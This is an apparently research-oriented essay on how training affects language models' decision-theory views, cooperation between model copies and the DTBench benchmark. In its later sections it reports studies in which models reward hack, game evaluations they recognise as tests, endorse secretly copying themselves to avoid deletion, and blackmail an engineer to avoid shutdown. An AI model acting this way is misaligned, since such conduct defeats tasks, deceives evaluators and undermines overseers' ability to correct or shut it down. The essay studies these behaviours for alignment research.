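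An overseer who grades choices without waiting for the result could also reward cooperation. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to get a high score from an overseer, where the score is the overseer's estimate of how good the chosen act is. The outcome depends on both the decision theory the agent uses to pursue the score and the one the overseer uses to calculate it. Suppose an overseer who uses EDT sees that one copy has cooperated and doesn't know what the other has done. If the overseer thinks d is above 1/2, cooperation gets the higher score. Even a CDT agent would then cooperate, because cooperating causes it to score higher. But if the overseer already knows how often the model cooperates, that knowledge screens off the correlation, and defection gets the higher score.

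Another approach is to change how the agent learns. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the theorem of Bell and colleagues as a reason to develop agents that evaluate whole policies instead of single acts, and implements one such agent for simple problems like Newcomb's.

The Kimi researchers also considered training or instructing a model to pick the policy that would be best for every copy to follow, and then to follow it. In the usual game this means always cooperating, so their training would have no defections to reinforce. They point out that this approach could fail if defecting against a cooperator had a payoff of 4 instead of 2. The best common policy would then be to cooperate 75% of the time and defect 25% of the time, and the training would reinforce those defections. If the model can't reliably randomize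 for itself, its rate of defection could creep upward until it always defects. An outside source of random numbers might prevent this, since the model could then use a fixed rule to turn each number into a choice.

It is unclear how rewarding models for cooperating with their copies would affect their answers to questions about decision theory. One participant in the discussion expected the opposite of the Kimi result, with models moving toward EDT, FDT or UDT because they associate those theories with cooperation in such games. Another thought that companies have a commercial reason only to produce something like son-of-CDT. Such a model would cooperate with copies where its developer benefits, perhaps by considering what the developer would want, but it would have no reason to cooperate with distant agents that its developer can't affect. The Kimi experiment didn't include a run with a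 team reward, which would have directly tested the first prediction.

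## Does training on texts about decision theory change how a model behaves?

Rewarding Kimi's choices in games changed its stated views on decision theory. Training on texts about decision theory could also change a model's choices. This may already have happened to some extent, since language models are trained on philosophy papers and forum arguments about Newcomb's problem.

A test of this could measure whether a model can work out what a decision theory recommends, which theory it endorses, or what it does when its choice has consequences.

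### What DTBench measures

DTBench measures the first two. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 407 capability questions, which have correct answers, and 130 attitude questions, which don't. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. Random guessing gets 40% of the capability questions right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right.

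*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* includes a sample question of each kind. In the capability question, Alice is about to play Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the model has to decide whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. Without the mask, an EDT player sees what is in the boxes, takes both, and averages $11,000 against a 99% accurate predictor that takes the mask into account. With it, she can't see the contents, so she takes one box and averages $990,000. A CDT player takes both boxes either way and gains nothing from the mask.

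In the attitude question, two exact copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. One chooses first, but the other doesn't see that choice. The model picks "cooperate" or "defect".

A model that gives the EDT answer to most attitude questions may not favour EDT. In the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, members of the DTBench team explain that EDT and FDT almost always agree on these questions, few of which resemble the smoking lesion problem or the coin toss in which only an updateless agent pays after losing. Opus 4.7 mostly chooses EDT answers but denies endorsing EDT when asked directly. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 of its answers. The early-2026 models in *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* took one box and chose to smoke, as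 FDT recommends, though an EDT agent that knows its own desires might do the same. The attitude score is therefore best read as a measure of how often a model rejects CDT.

Some of the questions also measure other things. In one, an AI assistant notices that its user's program will produce an agent that acts more like CDT than EDT recommends, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as a CDT answer, but a model could give it simply because it thinks the user doesn't need to know.

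The wording of the prompt also affects a model's answer. One tester found that Claude Fable took both boxes when given a plain version of Newcomb's problem, but took one box when told to ignore the philosophers' consensus and think about its own position. Its first answer may have been partly deference to that consensus.

A model has nothing to gain or lose in either half of DTBench. The prisoner's dilemmas in the previous section come a little closer to measuring behaviour, but most of their payoffs were also just numbers in a prompt.

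### Why do more capable models reject CDT more often?

In 2026 the DTBench team compared the two halves of the benchmark across many models. Models that were better at applying decision theories also rejected CDT more often, with a correlation of about 0.8. The correlation was 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's, which means that differences in ability correspond to about 94% of the variation in attitudes for Anthropic and 30% for OpenAI. Leaving Anthropic out lowers the overall correlation only to 0.78, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's models.

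The simplest explanation is that better reasoners find CDT less convincing. Alternatively, all models may lean equally towards EDT answers, with the more capable ones just better at identifying them. To test this alternative, the team grouped capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. A model's general ability still helped to predict its attitude after they controlled for how well it understood that scenario, which is evidence against the alternative. But better reasoning alone would not easily explain why the correlation is so much weaker among OpenAI's models.

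Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date also correlates at 0.97 with attitudes, so anything the company changed steadily from one model to the next would fit the data about as well as reasoning does.

One such change could be that Anthropic trained more heavily on LessWrong, or on writing influenced by it. This would help explain why models name FDT, a theory much discussed on that forum, when the benchmark's attitude questions are mostly about EDT and CDT. Other companies' models could then have picked up the same views through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. People in the discussion suspect that Chinese companies distil from Claude, but they offer no direct evidence that this spread Claude's views on decision theory.

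Training models to work together is another possible explanation. The Kimi experiment shows that training against copies can push a model towards CDT, so this explanation works only if the training rewards cooperation. One participant notes that most of the multi-agent training they know of is not adversarial.

Companies could separate these explanations by testing a model at successive stages of its training. If it already rejects CDT after learning to predict text, multi-agent training can't be the source. If it starts rejecting CDT only during reinforcement learning, forum texts are less likely to be the main cause. A company could test the effect of the texts directly by training two otherwise identical models, one without any writing on decision theory. It could test distillation by training a student model on Claude's answers, with everything about decision theory removed, and checking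 whether the student still becomes more like Claude on DTBench.

Better questions would also help identify the cause. Forum posts often argue that an agent should pay $100 after losing the coin toss, whereas learning to cooperate with copies gives a model no obvious reason to pay. If a model became more likely to pay, that would therefore suggest that texts or reasoning caused the change. Comparing the same model at different levels of reasoning effort reveals little about the effect of reasoning, because the team found that extra effort hardly improves DTBench scores.

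### Teaching a model a written rule

No known experiment has trained a model on texts about decision theory and then measured its choices. The closest one concerns attitudes to risk. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of an agent that values a gain of x dollars at −e^(−0.01x), so that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. This agent prefers a sure $40 to a 50% chance of $100, which is worth about $38 to it, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5.

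The researchers put a description in the prompt of one copy of a model. They then trained a second copy, without the description in its prompt, to respond as the first would. The training questions were open-ended and did not include menus of gambles like those in the main test.

The training changed the models' choices a great deal, but their stated attitudes didn't always change too. One set of tests hid gambles inside larger tasks, presented them through software tools, replaced numerical probabilities with words, or asked the model to divide a budget. With the best description, Qwen3.5-9B made the recommended choice 90% of the time, up from 55%, but its agreement with statements expressing risk aversion only moved from 73% to 72%. Gemma-4-31B's agreement with such statements rose from 51% to 99%, but it then turned down every favourable bet in a test of whether it had learned the right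 degree of caution.

Dhoot and colleagues also tested the models on DTBench before and after training. As a control, they trained other copies on the personality of someone who looks after a small-town mineral collection. The table shows the share of attitude answers that agree with EDT, averaged over twelve versions of the risk-averse description.

| Model | Before training | Risk-averse description | Mineral collection |
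|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 53% | 59% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74% | 65% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 70% | 69% | 73% |

Dhoot and colleagues describe a small, consistent move towards causal reasoning, which they think suits a risk-averse agent. This is doubtful because the mineral collection, used as a control, lowered agreement with EDT about as much as the text on risk did on two of the four models. With 130 questions, each result also has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Only Qwen3.5-9B shows much of an effect beyond the control.

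Answers to a separate set of 300 questions about one-boxing moved in the opposite direction. Qwen3.5-9B's rate of one-boxing rose from 48% to 60% both after training on texts about risk aversion and after training on texts about minerals. Someone who used only this test, without a control, might have concluded that learning about risk makes a model less sympathetic to CDT, while someone who used only DTBench might have concluded the reverse.

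### Teaching by example

A model can also learn a rule from worked examples and apply it to new subjects. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained six small models to decide whether to act on an uncertain event. If acting needlessly costs c₁ and failing to act when needed costs c₂, acting is best when the event's probability is at least c₁/(c₁ + c₂). In one example, a college decides whether to support a student who may drop out. Needless support costs 100 and missing a dropout costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the probability of dropping out is above about 9%.

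The training examples used each model's own earlier probability estimates, so they taught the rule without specifying what probabilities the model should assign. In many cases, the models applied the rule to subjects and wordings that weren't in the training. But two models that learn the rule perfectly can still choose differently if their estimates differ. For example, a model that puts the risk of dropping out at 15% offers support, while one that puts it at 5% does nothing.

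In studies of cooperation, a preference can look like a decision theory. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on reasoning and choices in simple economic games. One version was meant to maximize its own payoff. The other was meant to be Kantian, giving weight κ to the payoff it would get if the other player followed the same strategy, and weight 1 − κ to the payoff it actually expects.

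In the usual game, let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. For the Kantian agent,

cooperating is worth (1 − κ)(2p − 1) + κ

defecting is worth (1 − κ)2p

and the difference is 2κ − 1. So it cooperates if κ is above 1/2, which is the condition for an EDT agent with κ in place of d. But d depends on the partner and κ doesn't. The Kantian agent would cooperate just as readily with a stranger whose choice it knew had nothing to do with its own.

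Before this training, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time when it moved first in a prisoner's dilemma where the second player would see its move, compared with 30% for people. It did so although it predicted that only about half of other players would do the same, and its choices hardly changed with the payoffs.

The training also affected how the models set prices in competition with another firm. When the prompt encouraged competition, the self-interested version charged the standard competitive price and the Kantian version charged less. Under the formula, a Kantian firm should charge more, because two similar firms that always charge the same price earn most by charging what a monopolist would. The Kantian model may have learned a general idea of fair dealing along with, or instead of, the rule in its training examples.

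### Documents that describe behaviour without showing it

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* is closer to how forum posts might affect a model. Researchers generate many texts that describe something as true, then train the model further on them. The texts don't demonstrate the behaviour the researchers want to affect.

Hu, Wright and colleagues used this method at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One set of documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and another described Claude as never doing it. Both sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so any difference between their effects would come mostly from their claims. The table gives the rate of reward hacking on a range of generated tasks.

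| Model | No documents | "Claude never does it" | "Claude often does it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the main series | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |

Documents can therefore change behaviour without containing any examples of it, but these changes are small given that the models were trained on 92 to 150 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of this text. One of the other models didn't hack more after training on documents that describe Claude as a frequent hacker. The effects also became much weaker after the training that companies normally use to turn a text predictor into an assistant, though that training may have hidden some of the influence instead of removing it. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models to be helpful and then rewarded them for hacking. Models that had earlier been trained on the documents describing Claude as a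 hacker sought reward substantially more than the others.

*Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs*, presented at ICML 2026, applies the method to models that behave differently when they recognize a test. Training on documents about cooperating with evaluators closed 70% to 100% of the gap between test and normal behaviour in five of seven settings. In the other two, it did about as well as training on control documents. With GPT-4.1-mini, the gap started at 5%. The cooperative documents reduced it to 0%, the control documents left it unchanged, and documents against cooperation increased it to 20%.

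A new belief may change a model's behavior in only some of the situations where it seems relevant. In another 2026 experiment, a researcher trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents about an invented scientific finding that advanced language models are moral persons. The model accepted this on most measures of belief. On 50 questions about an AI that had stolen money from its user, the share of answers siding with the AI rose from almost nothing to 38%. In an interview about AI welfare, the model called itself a moral person and endorsed secretly copying itself to avoid deletion. But in five workplace scenarios, including one where it was told to delete another AI, it acted much as it had before. The researcher ran each scenario only about five times, so small changes could have gone unnoticed.

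Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results for anyone hoping to teach a theory, in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in very similar situations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for the conduct, misconduct fell to about 3%. Conversations in which Claude advised a user about an ethical dilemma worked equally well with far less text, although Claude faced no dilemma itself.

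They also trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. That later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents, which may explain why the effect didn't fade as the effects that Hu and colleagues found did. Similarly, the effect of a text in favour of FDT might last if the model then learned to work in teams, and fade if it learned to compete with its copies.

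Even after this training, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. A model could similarly learn that Claude accepts FDT without treating FDT as its own view. Ordinary writing on decision theory may have less effect than the constitution documents, because those documents described how Claude behaves and why, whereas a typical forum post on Newcomb's problem is about what an ideal agent, or the reader, should do.

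### Would the same texts make different models correlate?

If several companies' models learn FDT from the same forum posts, those posts are a shared cause of the models' choices, even though the models have different weights. How much correlation this produces depends on how strongly the posts affect behaviour.

The formula for copies that share an unknown probability gives a rough answer. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that two models have both learned from a text or that neither has. Let a be the probability that each model cooperates if they have, b the probability if they haven't, and m the average of a and b. If nothing else connects the models,

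d = (a − b)² / (4m(1 − m)).

For d to reach 1/2, the text would have to raise cooperation from about 15% to 85%. The documents about reward hacking had a much smaller effect. If two models responded as the largest one did, with reward hacking rising from 4.7% to 9.1%, d would be about 0.01. The much larger change in blackmail that Kutasov and colleagues achieved would give a d of about 0.22. An observer who had already tested both models would again put d at 0.

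A direct test would compare the choices of different models before and after they learn from the same texts. The obvious measure is how often they match, but this can mislead. If both models cooperate in a fraction m of the problems, they match by chance at a rate of m² + (1 − m)², and

d = (match rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate).

Suppose two models each cooperate half the time and make the same choice in 60% of problems. They would match in 50% by chance, so d is 0.2. After training, they each cooperate 95% of the time and match in 92% of problems. They would now match in 90.5% by chance, so d falls to about 0.16. The models agree far more often than before, but each one's choice is slightly weaker evidence about the other's.

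The experiment could work as follows:

1. Take models from several companies and generate three sets of documents of the same length. One argues for FDT, one argues for CDT using the same problems and vocabulary, and one is about minerals.
2. Train some pairs of models on the same set and some on opposing sets. In other pairs, train only one model and leave the other alone.
3. Give each pair new problems with varied payoffs and partners. Some partners should be copies, some should always cooperate, and some should see the model's move and return it in kind. Each theory then recommends cooperating in some problems and defecting in others.
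4. Make the points matter, for example by letting them determine how much computing time a model gets for a task it is working on.
5. Calculate d for each pair before the documents, after them, and again after ordinary assistant training.

If the theory in the documents is responsible, d should rise more for pairs trained on the same theory than for pairs trained on texts about minerals, and it should rise less or fall for pairs trained on opposing theories. DTBench's capability questions would help show whether any change came from a better understanding of the problems.

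The pairs in which only one model changes most closely resemble an agent adopting a new procedure alone. Suppose model B already follows FDT fairly reliably, and researchers train only model A. If A's choices then track B's on problems that neither has seen, A has become more like B although B hasn't changed, as with the device refitted to multiply. If A just cooperates more often, the match rate may rise while d doesn't.

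The researchers could also ask each model for the two probabilities that make up d, since an EDT agent acts on its own estimate of d. Invented similarity scores changed models' choices without changing the real correlation. Training on a shared text could instead make two models correlates without either one taking the correlation into account.
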